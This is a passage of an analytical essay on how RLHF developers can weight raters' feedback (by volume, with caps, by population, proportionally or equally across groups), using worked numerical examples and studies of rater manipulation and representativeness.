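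The argument from stakes fails almost completely for paid raters. They may never use the product, and the developer's budget and local pay rates largely determine how many comparisons they make. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a platform's contracting process can select the raters, and that the way feedback is collected determines which preferences the developer observes.

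### Working without demographic records

Volume weighting doesn't require a developer to ask raters about their ethnicity, religion or politics, or to decide where one group ends and another begins. These are advantages, especially for a consumer product whose users haven't agreed to share such details. Giving each person equal weight doesn't require demographic records either, only an identifier that shows which comparisons came from the same account.

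Without some information about who the raters are, a developer can't find out which groups the volume weights favour or check whether the premise about stakes is true.

### Gaining influence by supplying more comparisons

If weights follow volume, a group can gain influence by rating more. Suppose B supplies a share b of the comparisons, and A and C divide the rest in the ratio of their populations, 6 to 1. If the fitted reward is a plain weighted average of the group rewards, the scores are

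X = 12(1 − b)/7, Y = 2b, Z = 1 + (1 − b)/7.

Y overtakes Z when 2b exceeds 1 + (1 − b)/7, so b must be greater than 8/15, or about 53%. B is 30% of the population, so it gets its favourite reply once its members each supply more than 8/3 times as many comparisons as each person outside B. Pooled training, which ranks replies by Borda count, has almost the same threshold, 52.9%.

That takes a modest amount of work. Suppose 100 raters, in proportion to the population, would normally make 100 comparisons each, with 7,000 coming from A and C and 3,000 from B. B would then need more than 8,000. At 12 comparisons an hour, each of its 30 members would have to work about 14 extra hours, for which paid raters would earn wages. One member could also make up the difference alone with about 5,100 comparisons. Anthropic's 20 busiest workers would have averaged roughly 6,800 each if they supplied 80% of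 its HH dataset.

B's members can report their true preferences in all of these extra comparisons, so checks for careless or inconsistent answers would not flag them. Fixed population weights would keep B's share at 30% however many comparisons its members made.

### Misreporting preferences

Raters can also gain influence by reporting preferences they don't have, and the two tactics work together. The table shows the share of comparisons B needs for Y to win under pooled training if A and C report honestly. The shares are calculated for unlimited data in which all three pairs of replies appear equally often.

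| How B's members choose | Share B needs | Comparisons per member, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly, sometimes picking the reply they like less | 53% | 2.6 times |
| Always the reply they like better | 41% | 1.6 times |
| Always Y, and Z over X 81% of the time | 37% | 1.4 times |

The strategy in the last row works best because always picking Z over X would help Z, Y's closest rival at that point. Misreporting can help a group even if it supplies no extra comparisons. If B supplies 30% of the data and always picks the reply its members like better, the winner changes from X, their least preferred reply, to Z, their second choice.

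Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study misreporting alone. Each of k raters judges the same fixed number of pairs and can answer according to a false reward function. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a better result by doing this.

They show with a small example that adding up the raters' estimated rewards fails this test. Reply a scores ½ on each of two features, while reply b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. The first rater cares only about the first feature and the second rater only about the second. If both report honestly, reply a totals 1 and reply b totals ¾, so the method picks reply a and the first rater gets ½. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, reply a's total drops to ½. The method then picks reply b, which gives the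 first rater ¾ and the second rater nothing. A similar lie works against a worst-group objective.

In the worst case, one dishonest rater can reduce average utility almost to zero. The proof uses a reply that scores very highly on a feature nobody cares about, gives the dishonest rater a tiny benefit, and gives everyone else nothing. The rater claims to care intensely about the irrelevant feature, so the method selects that reply. The rater can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined because the others all have weak preferences. A developer could rule out this case by limiting how strong any one person's reported preferences can be relative to the others', but smaller lies could still benefit the liar.

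Strategyproofness can also lower average utility. Using a classic theorem about voting, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k raters achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 1% with 100 raters. Such a method must in effect follow one rater, pick between two fixed options, or choose at random among rules of these kinds.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable result for a narrower setting where the model chooses between two options and people's rewards are linear in fixed features. They prove that a pooled model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a rater at random for each question and copying that rater's choice, as long as training and use involve the same mix of questions. If raters are also perfectly consistent, nobody gains by lying. In the table above, by contrast, raters sometimes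 answer inconsistently and the developer trains the model to give the top-scoring reply.

In this result, a rater's chance of being drawn is their share of the comparisons. Answering honestly is a rater's best strategy only if these shares are fixed in advance. Under volume weighting, raters can raise their own share by supplying more comparisons, without changing how they answer. Someone who supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons has a 1% chance of being drawn, and another 100 would raise it to about 2%.

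Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the raters' rewards instead of the sum. Their method estimates each rater's reward coefficients separately, takes the median of each coefficient across raters, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimate. The gain from lying then shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. This guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature of the replies independently of the others.

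Taking the median lets extra comparisons make a rater's estimate more precise without giving that rater more weight. But the claim that the method converges on the highest average utility assumes that the median rater is close to the average one. In the 70/30 example, the median favours the majority's reply however many raters take part, although the average favours the minority's.

Another approach is to use payments to encourage honesty. Park and colleagues ask raters to report probabilities instead of single choices, and set charges so that honest reporting is each rater's best option. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. It is also difficult to test whether a system is vulnerable to dishonest raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes learned auction rules that seemed safe from false bids because the search for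 profitable lies during training was too weak. A developer who simulates dishonest raters could miss profitable lies for the same reason.

### Caps per rater

The simplest way to limit the influence of people who supply very many comparisons is to cap each person's total weight. For each rater over the cap, a developer can discard the excess comparisons or keep them all and weight each one by the cap divided by the rater's total. If the HH and PRISM datasets were merged with a cap of 18 comparisons per person, discarding the excess would remove about 99% of HH. Weighting each HH comparison by about 1/80 would keep all of them and give HH's 115 raters roughly 7% of the total weight, which matches their share of the people.

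The cap has to be close to the number of comparisons an ordinary rater makes. In the next table, the 100 raters again match the population. The 70 from A and C make 100 comparisons each, while B's 30 make 400 each. The last column uses the plain weighted average.

| Cap per rater | B's share of counted comparisons | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Y |
| 300 | 56% | Y |
| 200 | 46% | Z |
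| 100 | 30% | X |

A cap of 100 restores the population result because the raters were already representative. If B had supplied 80% of the raters, it would still have had 80% of the weight under the same cap. Caps also don't prevent misreporting, and they limit people whose heavy use reflects a real need. A developer who accepts the argument from stakes would therefore want a looser cap, which leaves more room for manipulation.

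People can get around a cap by opening more accounts. If each of B's 30 members opened two extra accounts and reached the cap of 100 on all three, B would have 56% of the weight and Y would win again. Driss and colleagues use 10,000 examples that Arena flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, so fake participation is a practical concern for feedback from the public.

Every ordinary way of counting votes can reward people for voting more than once. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers rules under which nobody gains by voting twice and nobody loses by voting. Suppose a second voter has the same preferences as the first. The outcome without the second vote must be at least as good for both, or the first voter would gain by voting twice. The outcome with it must be at least as good too, or the second voter would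 lose by voting. Since the rankings have no ties, the two outcomes must be the same. The rule therefore ignores duplicate votes, and ten people with the same preferences have the same influence as ten thousand.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) shows that only one kind of rule remains if the rule must also treat all options alike and withstand extra votes that differ from the voter's real one. With some fixed probability, this rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random, chooses one if every voter prefers it, and tosses a coin between them if voters disagree. A and B disagree about every pair in the example, so each of the three replies would win a third of the time.

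Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, find that when extra votes are costly, a rule for choosing between two options can be immune to them and still choose the majority's favourite with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows. The probability stays relatively low if the rule must also withstand groups who share the cost of extra votes. A cap therefore works best where the developer verifies identities, as it can when it hires raters directly, and worst where anyone can open a free account.

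## Weighting by population

Capping the number of comparisons per rater evens out raters' influence, but it doesn't account for people who never rated a reply. Population weighting accounts for them by setting each group's welfare weight to its share of the people the model is meant to serve, however many comparisons its members supplied.

### One person, one weight

The main argument is utilitarian. Only people have welfare, and a group's welfare is simply that of its members. If person i gets welfare u_i from a reply and everyone counts the same, the developer should maximise the average over all n people:

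W = (1/n) Σ_i u_i.

Sorting people into groups leaves this average unchanged. If group g has n_g members with an average welfare of ū_g, then

W = Σ_g (n_g / n) · ū_g,

so each group's weight is its share of the people. It makes no difference where the developer draws the lines. Splitting group A in the three-group example into two groups of 30% with the same rewards leaves the scores of X, Y and Z at 1.2, 0.6 and 1.1. If groups had equal weights, the same split would change the scores.

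Harsanyi also argued for the average by imagining someone who chooses for society with an equal chance of being any of its members. In the example, that person has a 60% chance of belonging to A, and X gives the highest expected reward. A cautious person might still choose Z, giving up 0.1 points on average to be sure of at least 1. Harsanyi's utilities already account for this caution because they are derived from choices between lotteries, which reflect each person's attitude to risk. Rewards fitted to comparisons don't account for it, because raters choose between two definite replies. The thought experiment therefore gives weaker support for adding up rewards than for adding up Harsanyi's utilities.

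Shirali and colleagues hold that weighting groups other than by population treats people unequally and needs strong justification, and they add that it is rare in practice. It may be rare when developers choose the weights, but pooled training routinely produces very unequal weights without anyone having to justify them.

The harder objection is that a comparison may not describe the rater's own welfare. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that raters who compare two replies can't separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. Suppose 1 of the 2 points that A's members give X reflects a belief that other people should hear it. Counting only what X does for A's members would cut their reward to 1 and X's score to 0.6, so Z would win. The one-person-one-weight argument applies only to the personal part of the reward, because otherwise A's members would get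 a say over B's welfare as well as their own.

People can also be wrong about what is good for them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, give the example of participants who want a humanlike model despite evidence that such models do harm. They also suggest that a person's position may affect how well they can judge what counts as harm. If a comparison is evidence about a fact or about harm to someone else, a developer has reason to weight it by the rater's reliability, and the equal worth of people no longer justifies weighting by headcount.

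### Which people count

Weighting by population requires choosing which population to count. Under the utilitarian argument, everyone's welfare counts, so the sum should include everyone the model affects. Developers usually have to settle for a population they can measure, such as the adults of one country or the people with accounts.

The choice can decide the result. Suppose the shares in the three-group example describe the adults of one country. A second country has four times as many adults, of whom 15% share A's preferences, 75% share B's and 10% share C's. Half the adults in the smaller country use the model, compared with 5% in the larger one.

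| Reference population | Weights for A, B, C | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the smaller country | 60%, 30%, 10% | **1.20** | 0.60 | 1.10 | X |
| The model's users | 47%, 43%, 10% | 0.94 | 0.86 | **1.10** | Z |
| Adults in both countries | 24%, 66%, 10% | 0.48 | **1.32** | 1.10 | Y |

Each person counts once in all three rows. Weighting by users is the easiest to carry out, but people whom the model serves badly stop using it and are then no longer counted. Weighting by the adults of one country gives no weight to foreign users.

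Real datasets rarely match any of these populations. PRISM is among the most international, and Kirk and colleagues deliberately recruited from many countries, but its 1,500 participants are still far from representative of the world's population. The table compares the share of participants born in each region with that region's rough share of the world's population.

| Region of birth | Share of PRISM participants | Share of world population |
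|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 19% | 1% |
| Rest of Europe | 21% | 8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 10% | 8% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 9% | less than 1% |
| Africa | 8% | 19% |
| Asia and the Middle East | 7% | 59% |
| Northern America outside the United States | 3% | less than 1% |

The large British and American shares in PRISM come from two samples that the researchers matched to census data on age, ethnicity and gender. These samples made PRISM representative of the two countries but less representative of the world.

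Kirk and colleagues found signs that the choice matters for real preferences. They ranked 21 language models using participants' ratings of the models' replies in conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, because PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia (excluding the Middle East) and 118 born in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

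Some of the people a model affects can't take part in rating it. PRISM admitted only adults, as most rating work does, although children use chatbots too. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed data on kidney allocation by algorithm, where the preferences come from survey participants but the decisions affect patients. Weighting the participants equally gives each an equal vote on other people's treatment. That may be a reasonable way to make public policy, but the welfare argument doesn't show that it is.

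### Samples that stand in for a population

After choosing a population, a developer still has to learn its preferences from a sample. In the three-group example, X beats Z by only 0.1 points, so a small sample often gives the wrong answer. Even if the developer knew every sampled person's rewards exactly, X would come first in about 57% of random samples of 10 people, about 80% of samples of 100, and almost all samples of 1,000.

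Kirk and colleagues studied the same problem with real ratings, asking how people are affected when they use a model that others chose. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each sample's feedback. They approximated this by taking the model each sample rated highest on average, out of the 21 existing models, and measuring how well it suited other people.

The researchers drew samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative American sample, and samples of 100 from men only, white people only, and people aged 45 or over. They repeated the draws many times and compared the results for the whole American sample and three groups: people who weren't men, people who weren't white, and people under 45. They measured welfare both as the average rating people gave the chosen model and as the share of conversations in which people picked it when it appeared.

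When the sample was smaller, the model chosen was more likely to be one that people liked less on average. This is partly because smaller samples had fewer comparisons between each pair of models. Each pair had about 168 comparisons with 1,246 participants, about 14 with 100, and one with 10.

Sampling from a single group tended to reduce the welfare of the people left out. For example, American women and non-binary people did worse when 100 men chose the model than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose it.

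Samples of 100 white people appeared to choose better models for the American population as a whole than representative samples of the same size, although those models were worse for people who weren't white. This may be because white participants were a majority with fairly similar preferences, so a sample drawn only from them was less noisy. A developer who looked only at average welfare would have preferred the unrepresentative sample.

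Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that matching on age, ethnicity and gender doesn't make a sample of this size representative in other respects. They also acknowledge that people may use the rating scale differently, although the measure based on choices gave similar results. A third limit they acknowledge is that participants wrote their own prompts, so a group may have preferred a model because it handled that group's topics well. A British version of the experiment gave similar results.

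The study also suggests a limit on what any choice of weights can achieve. The most popular model among Americans won only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but another model still won most of those conversations.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel from PRISM's raters. The panel had to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with each category within 10% of its target. The largest panel that met these limits had 145 people. They trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, using either the panel's comparisons or everyone's.

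Sana and colleagues tested the models with 75 principles produced by a separate representative panel of Americans. Models trained on the 145-person panel ranked first under all six methods of combining the test results, although they had far less training data than models trained on the full pool. Models trained on all the data, with raters weighted by their chance of selection, ranked between the two. The differences grew with model size.

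This is some of the most direct evidence that representative raters change what a model learns. But it comes from one dataset and one draw of the panel, so part of the advantage could be due to who happened to be chosen. Each panel member also had equal weight, while the baseline was unweighted, so the design doesn't fully separate the effect of demographics from the effect of limiting prolific raters.

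Sana and colleagues also drew the panel from PRISM's worldwide pool, so it included raters recruited in several countries, not only Americans. A Kenyan and an Ohioan of the same age, education and religion could fill the same place. The panel was "representative" only in the sense that it was matched on seven characteristics one at a time, which guarantees neither the right combinations of them nor the right nationality.

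Trained reward models seem to favour some groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used PRISM and OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion surveys, to compare the opinions that reward models score highly with those of demographic groups. The models were consistently closer to some groups than to others. But the match varied more between reward models than between groups, so the raters are probably not the only cause.

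There are also reasons besides welfare to recruit representative raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares an unrepresentative pool to the absence of minorities from politics and art, which wrongs them whatever decisions result. On that view, a developer should recruit representative raters even if a narrower sample would produce a model that people liked more on average.

### Majorities that win every time

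Population weighting differs from majority rule because strong preferences count for more. If X harmed B's members and gave them a reward of −1 instead of 0, X's score would fall to 0.9 and Z would win, even though A is 60% of the population. But a majority with ordinary preferences can still win on every question.

Suppose the model answers 100 prompts like the one in the example. If a different 60% of people are in A's position each time, everyone gets their favourite reply about 60 times. If the same 60% are in A's position every time, they always get their favourite and the other 40% never do. The average reward is 1.2 per prompt in both cases, so they score equally under the weighted sum.

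Utilitarians can object that this misdescribes welfare, because getting one's way for the hundredth time probably matters less than getting it for the first. Suppose a person's welfare is the square root of their total reward over the 100 prompts. Average welfare is then 8.5 if the model always gives X and 10.4 if it always gives Z, so the utilitarian should choose Z, the compromise, with no change to the weights. Ordinary RLHF can't reach that conclusion, because a reward model scores each reply separately, without accounting for who lost on the previous 99 prompts.

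Wojtowicz and colleagues show another remedy, which maximises the weighted sum of welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. They measure welfare relative to a random choice between two replies, which avoids the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry rewards. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is a special case of their method.

In the three-group example, requiring B to average at least 0.5 points would make the model give X half the time and Z the other half. The population average would fall only from 1.2 to 1.15. Raising the minimum to 1 would make the model give Z every time and lower the average to 1.1. The developer has to choose the minimum, and a high minimum for a small group can override the population weights almost completely.

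How often lasting majorities arise is an empirical question. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that PRISM's participants were divided about how humanlike a model should be and how strict its guardrails should be. If the people who want a humanlike model are not the same people who want loose guardrails, most users will get their way on some questions and not on others. Where people divide by language, religion or party on many questions, the same people are more likely to lose on all of them.

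### Weight in the sum and share of the output

A group's weight in the sum can differ from the share of the model's replies that match its first choice. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small, the population-weighted model gives reply X almost every time. Groups B and C have 30% and 10% of the weight, so 40% of people rank one of their favourites first, but the model almost never gives either reply.

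A larger penalty spreads the replies out but doesn't make them proportional to how many people like each one best. Only 10% of people like Z best, but it made up about 37% of the output in the earlier calculation with β at 1, because it is the compromise for everyone else.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that each group's share of the model's replies should match its share of the population. In their example, slightly more than half of people prefer reply 1 and the rest prefer reply 2. Both RLHF and Nash learning, when nothing ties them to a starting model, give reply 1 every time. If a handful of people change sides, both give reply 2 every time. Kim and colleagues object that these outputs don't reflect the nearly even split, and that a tiny error in the data can reverse them.

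They define groups by their favourite reply. Let w_k be the share of people who rank reply k first, and π(k) the probability that the model gives it. The model satisfies population-proportional alignment at level α if

π(k) / w_k ≥ α for every reply k that someone ranks first.

At α = 1, each reply's frequency equals the share of people who rank it first. At α = 0.5, every group gets at least half its share. The definition ignores second choices, so it does not distinguish B's members, who would accept Z, from people who would hate it.

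### Learning proportions from comparisons

Exact proportionality requires knowing how many people rank each reply first, which anonymous comparisons don't reveal. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations that produce identical data.

| Population | Rankings, best to worst | Share of people who rank reply 1, 2, 3 first |
|---|---|---|
| Three camps | 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2, a third of people each | 33%, 33%, 33% |
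| Two camps | 1-2-3 for two-thirds, 3-2-1 for one-third | 67%, 0%, 33% |

In both populations, reply 1 beats reply 2, reply 1 beats reply 3 and reply 2 beats reply 3, each two-thirds of the time. A method that receives only these win rates must give the same output for both populations, so it can't be exactly proportional in both. As with the average reward, recording who made each comparison would solve the problem, since the developer could then work out each person's favourite reply.

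Kim and colleagues work with an upper limit instead. Everyone who ranks a reply first prefers it to every alternative, so the share of such people can't exceed the reply's lowest win rate against any alternative. Call that lowest win rate u_k. Their method gives each reply a probability in proportion to its limit:

π(k) = u_k / Σ_j u_j.

The table applies the method to the three-group example, assuming that raters always choose the reply they like better and that C's members split evenly between X and Y.

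| Reply | People who rank it first | Lowest win rate | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 46% |
| Y | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Z | 10% | 40% | 31% |

Z gets three times its share because B's members prefer it to X, and nobody can tell from the data that they like Y even more. The lowest win rates add up to 1.3, and Kim and colleagues prove that every group gets at least its share divided by this total, which here is 77% of its share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons. With only two replies, the total is 1, so the output is exactly proportional. For both populations above, the method gives 50%, 25% and 25%, and each group gets at least 75% of its share.

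The guarantee weakens as the number of replies grows. When M replies all tie with one another, no method can guarantee a group more than 2/M of its share, which is 20% with 10 replies. Half the people might rank one reply first while the other half rank it last, and a method that has only the tied win rates can't identify that reply. A chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of replies, so in practice a developer has to sort them into a few kinds before the idea is useful, and that sorting again determines who counts as a group.

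### The bound on manipulation

The method also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. Kim and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF is vulnerable to this with an example in which 30% of people rank three replies 1-2-3, 45% rank them 2-1-3 and 25% rank them 3-1-2. Reply 1 has the highest Borda count, so RLHF always gives it. If the 45% pretend to rank reply 1 last, the model always gives reply 2 instead.

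Under the proportional method, reply 2 starts with 36% of the output, and the same lie raises it to 45%, the group's true share.

The general bound follows from the lowest win rates. A group gains nothing by lying about its own favourite, so its best tactic is to push the other replies' limits down. Those limits can't fall below the share of people who honestly rank each reply first, and for all the other groups together that share is 1 − w_k. The probability of the group's favourite is therefore at most

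u_k / (u_k + 1 − w_k) ≤ (1 + w_k) / 2.

Only a group that includes everybody could get its favourite all the time. The worst-case limit is loose, since a group with 2% of the population could in theory get its favourite 51% of the time. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it requires nearly everyone else to prefer that favourite to most alternatives. A group with under half the population can't lift its favourite above 50% if that favourite wins at most half of its closest contest.

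The bound applies only to a group's favourite, and a larger share of output for the favourite doesn't always leave the group better off. If B's members in the three-group example pretended to prefer X to Z, their favourite, Y, would rise from 23% to 29% of output, but Z would fall from 31% to 10%. Their average reward would drop from 0.77 to 0.67.

### Experiments with proportional output

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and then ran three tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model. In one, 1,000 simulated raters chose among 10 favourite colours. The other two used 52,000 prompts and two simulated groups, with 80% and 20% of the population. The groups disagreed in one of these about whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, and in the other about whether the tone should be friendly or unfriendly.

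The win rate is the chance that a random rater prefers the method's reply to a baseline reply. The baseline was a random film in the film test and the original model's reply in the other tests. The standard method is RLHF in the film test and direct preference optimisation in the others.

| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, standard | α, proportional | α, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60% | 78% | 0.49 | 0 |
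| Colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Tone | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

In the film and colour tests, as expected, proportional output gave every group something, but raters preferred the standard method's choices more often. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves the model gradually from proportional output to always giving the reply with the highest limit. At the second extreme, if one reply beats every rival by a majority, the model always gives it. No method can both do this and be proportional, because with a 60/40 split the 40% would get nothing.

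In the film test, a group that lied raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, by 1.2 under Nash learning and by less than 0.1 under a moderate setting of the new method.

The language-model results are weaker. With two kinds of reply, the theory guarantees α = 1, but the trained models reached 0.14 and 0.50. When the smaller group lost out in the expertise test, its kind of answer appeared about 3% of the time instead of 20%. Standard training did almost as well there. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this to mistakes by GPT-4.1, which classified the models' replies. They describe the results as initial evidence.

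### What proportional output costs

Utilitarians can reply that, if the weighted sum measures welfare, proportional output usually makes people worse off on average and never better off. The average reward of a mixture of replies is the weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed the best score. Giving X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10% yields an average of 1.01, compared with 1.2 for always giving X.

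In this example, even the minorities do worse under proportional output than if the model always gave Z. B's members would average 0.7 points instead of 1, and C's would average 0.2 instead of 2. Without information about who is asking, the model also gives some users another group's favourite. A user gets their own favourite 46% of the time under proportional output (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) and 60% of the time if the model always gives X.

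The loss can be much larger when the minority cares more. Suppose 90% of people prefer one reply by 0.1 points and 10% prefer another by 10 points. Always giving the minority's favourite yields an average of 1 point per person, while proportional output, which gives that reply a tenth of the time, yields 0.18. The same problem underlies the proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues that following a randomly chosen person can lose almost all of the achievable welfare.

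Defenders of proportionality reply that counting first choices requires no common unit of reward, so a group can't gain influence through a larger reward scale. The averages across the whole population (1.01 against 1.2, and 0.18 against 1) do depend on such a unit. Proportional output also helps when the same group is always in the majority. If welfare is the square root of total reward over 100 prompts, average welfare is 9.8 with proportional output, 8.5 with always giving X, and 10.4 with always giving Z.

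When no reply is wrong, as with favourite colours or styles of poem, a proportional model loses little that matters and shows users a wider range of replies. On a question of fact, it would repeat a false belief about as often as people hold it.

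## Giving every group the same weight

Population weighting and proportional output both tie a group's influence to its size. Equal weighting removes that link. With K groups, each gets a welfare weight of 1/K, and training maximises the plain average of the group rewards:

(1/K) · Σ_g E[ r_g(x, y) ].

When every group has the same weight, each member of a smaller group counts more than each member of a larger one. If there are K groups and group g makes up a share s_g of the population, each of its members has 1 / (K · s_g) times the weight they would have under population weighting.

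| Group | Share of population | Weight of the group | Weight of each member, relative to population weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1.11 |
| C | 10% | 33% | 3.33 |

A member of C counts six times as much as a member of A, because six times as many people share A's weight. If the groups were countries, each of Iceland's roughly 400,000 people would count about 3,500 times as much as each of India's 1.4 billion.

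In the example, equal weights select the compromise reply Z. Its population average is 1.1, compared with 1.2 for X, so a utilitarian would say that equal weighting loses 0.1 points per person. A developer could have several reasons to accept that loss.

### Protecting small groups from repeated defeat

One reason to give every group the same weight is that a small group may otherwise lose on every contested prompt. The argument assumes that the same people are usually in the minority, that losing every time is worse than the sum of the separate losses, and that equal weights prevent a small group from always losing.

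Utilitarians can accept that repeated losses hurt more, and the earlier square-root calculation showed that population weights then already favour the compromise. The last assumption is the weak one, because equal weights protect a group only when the other groups disagree with each other. If eight of ten groups have A's rewards, one has B's and one has C's, then X scores 1.6 and Z scores 1.1 under equal weights, so B and C lose just as they would under population weights.

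Equal weights can also produce the opposite result. Suppose 90% of people are in one group with A's rewards, and two groups of 5% each have B's rewards. Y scores 1.33 and X scores 0.67, so training selects Y, which gives the population an average of 0.2 points instead of the 1.8 that X would give. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006), a study of voting in unions of unequal states, warns that small districts with unweighted votes could impose decisions that most citizens oppose. If the 90% lose on every such prompt, equal weighting has only shifted the repeated losses from the minority to the majority.

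A minimum reward for each group, like the limits on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, deals with the problem more directly than equal weights do. It changes the model's behaviour only when a group would otherwise fall below it, while equal weights affect every prompt on which the groups disagree.

### Groups as parties with equal standing

Another argument for equal weights treats the shared model as an agreement between nations, language communities or religious traditions. Parties to an agreement often count equally whatever their size. The United States Senate gives every state two seats, and the United Nations General Assembly gives every country one vote.

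Utilitarians can reply that a nation has no welfare apart from that of its people. Someone who rejects that reply still has to show that the groups being weighted can be parties to an agreement, as nations can when they negotiate, consent and withdraw. People aged 45 to 54, or people with incomes over $100,000, have never agreed to anything as a body, and the same is true of many of the groups that developers can identify from rater records.

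The argument also applies only to matters that concern the parties equally. Icelandic speakers have a strong claim to decide what a good reply in Icelandic looks like, but that doesn't give them the same say as English speakers over replies in English. A developer can respect that claim by varying the weights with the prompt.

Some voting rules count both the number of members in favour and their sizes. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) recommends one called voting by count and account, which comes from the legal rulings of a seventeenth-century leader of a Moravian community. A motion passes only if its supporters make up a majority of the members and hold a majority of the total weight. The members agree on the weights beforehand and might base them on financial contributions, population or use of shared resources.

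A developer could adapt this rule by training the model only towards replies that raise both the equal average and the population average. If the starting model gives X, Y and Z equally often, its population average is 0.97 and its equal average is 0.89.

| Reply | Population average | Equal average | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.20 | 0.67 | No |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.67 | No |
| Z | 1.10 | 1.33 | Yes |

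But the result depends on the starting model. If that model always gave X, moving to Z would lower the population average, so the developer would have to keep X.

### Not knowing how large the groups are

A developer may know what each group wants but not how many users belong to it. Most chat products don't ask about religion or politics, for example. The weighted sum is linear in the population shares, so a utilitarian who is unsure of the shares should use their expected values. If the developer has no reason to think any group is larger than another, each of the K groups has an expected share of 1/K, and a utilitarian would choose equal weights too.

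Most developers know something about the groups' sizes. Censuses and opinion polls give rough sizes for many groups, which is enough to justify unequal weights. A developer who thinks group A's share is between 50% and 70%, with an expected value of 60%, should give A a weight of 60%.

Uncertainty about the shares is also a reason to prefer Z. Its population average is 1 plus C's share, so it can't fall below 1, while X's average could be anywhere from 0 to 2. This minimum comes from Z's rewards, and equal weights don't always select a reply with the same protection. In the example with groups of 90%, 5% and 5%, they select a reply that gives the 90% group no reward.

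### Correcting unequal data

Giving every group the same weight stops a group that supplies most of the comparisons from dominating. But the usual complaint about unequal data is that a group's share of the comparisons doesn't match its share of the people, and equal weights don't fix that mismatch. The table shows how much each comparison's weight would have to change in the three-group example.

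| Group | Share of comparisons | Multiplier to reach population weights | Multiplier to reach equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| B | 70% | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| C | 10% | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Group C supplies exactly its share of the comparisons and needs no correction, yet equal weighting more than triples its influence. Group A, the underrepresented group, gets only part of the increase it needs.

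Treating groups equally is more useful when collecting the data than when summing the rewards. Pollsters often interview extra members of small groups to measure those groups' views precisely, then weight those answers down when estimating national opinion. Similarly, a developer can collect the same number of comparisons from every group, fit each group's reward about equally well, and still weight the groups by population in the sum.

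### Splitting a group

The result of equal weighting depends on how the developer lists the groups. Suppose the developer records A as k separate subgroups, all with A's rewards. There are now k + 2 groups, and the scores are

X = 2k / (k + 2), Y = 2 / (k + 2), Z = (k + 3) / (k + 2).

| Subgroups of A | Total weight of A | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
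| 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | **1.33** | Z |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | **1.25** | Z |
| 3 | 60% | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.20 | X and Z tie |
| 4 | 67% | **1.33** | 0.33 | 1.17 | X |

X overtakes Z once k exceeds 3, although nobody's preferences have changed. Such splits can result from ordinary differences between survey forms. One form might list Christianity as a single religion while another lists four denominations, or one might use three age bands and another seven. Anyone who can influence the list can also increase their group's weight by asking for more entries, much as a user can get around a cap on comparisons by opening more accounts.

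The argument from ignorance has the same problem, because its result depends on how the groups are listed. A developer who knew nothing about the sizes of six groups, four of them subgroups of A, would expect A to make up two-thirds of the population. The same developer would expect one-third if the list had three groups and A was one of them.

The test shows that equal weights are arbitrary unless the developer can justify the list of groups. They can be justified for the member states of a union, because changing a form can't create more states, so a rule of one vote per state has a stable meaning. Population weights pass the test, but so does a worst-group objective, since listing a group twice doesn't change which group has the lowest reward.

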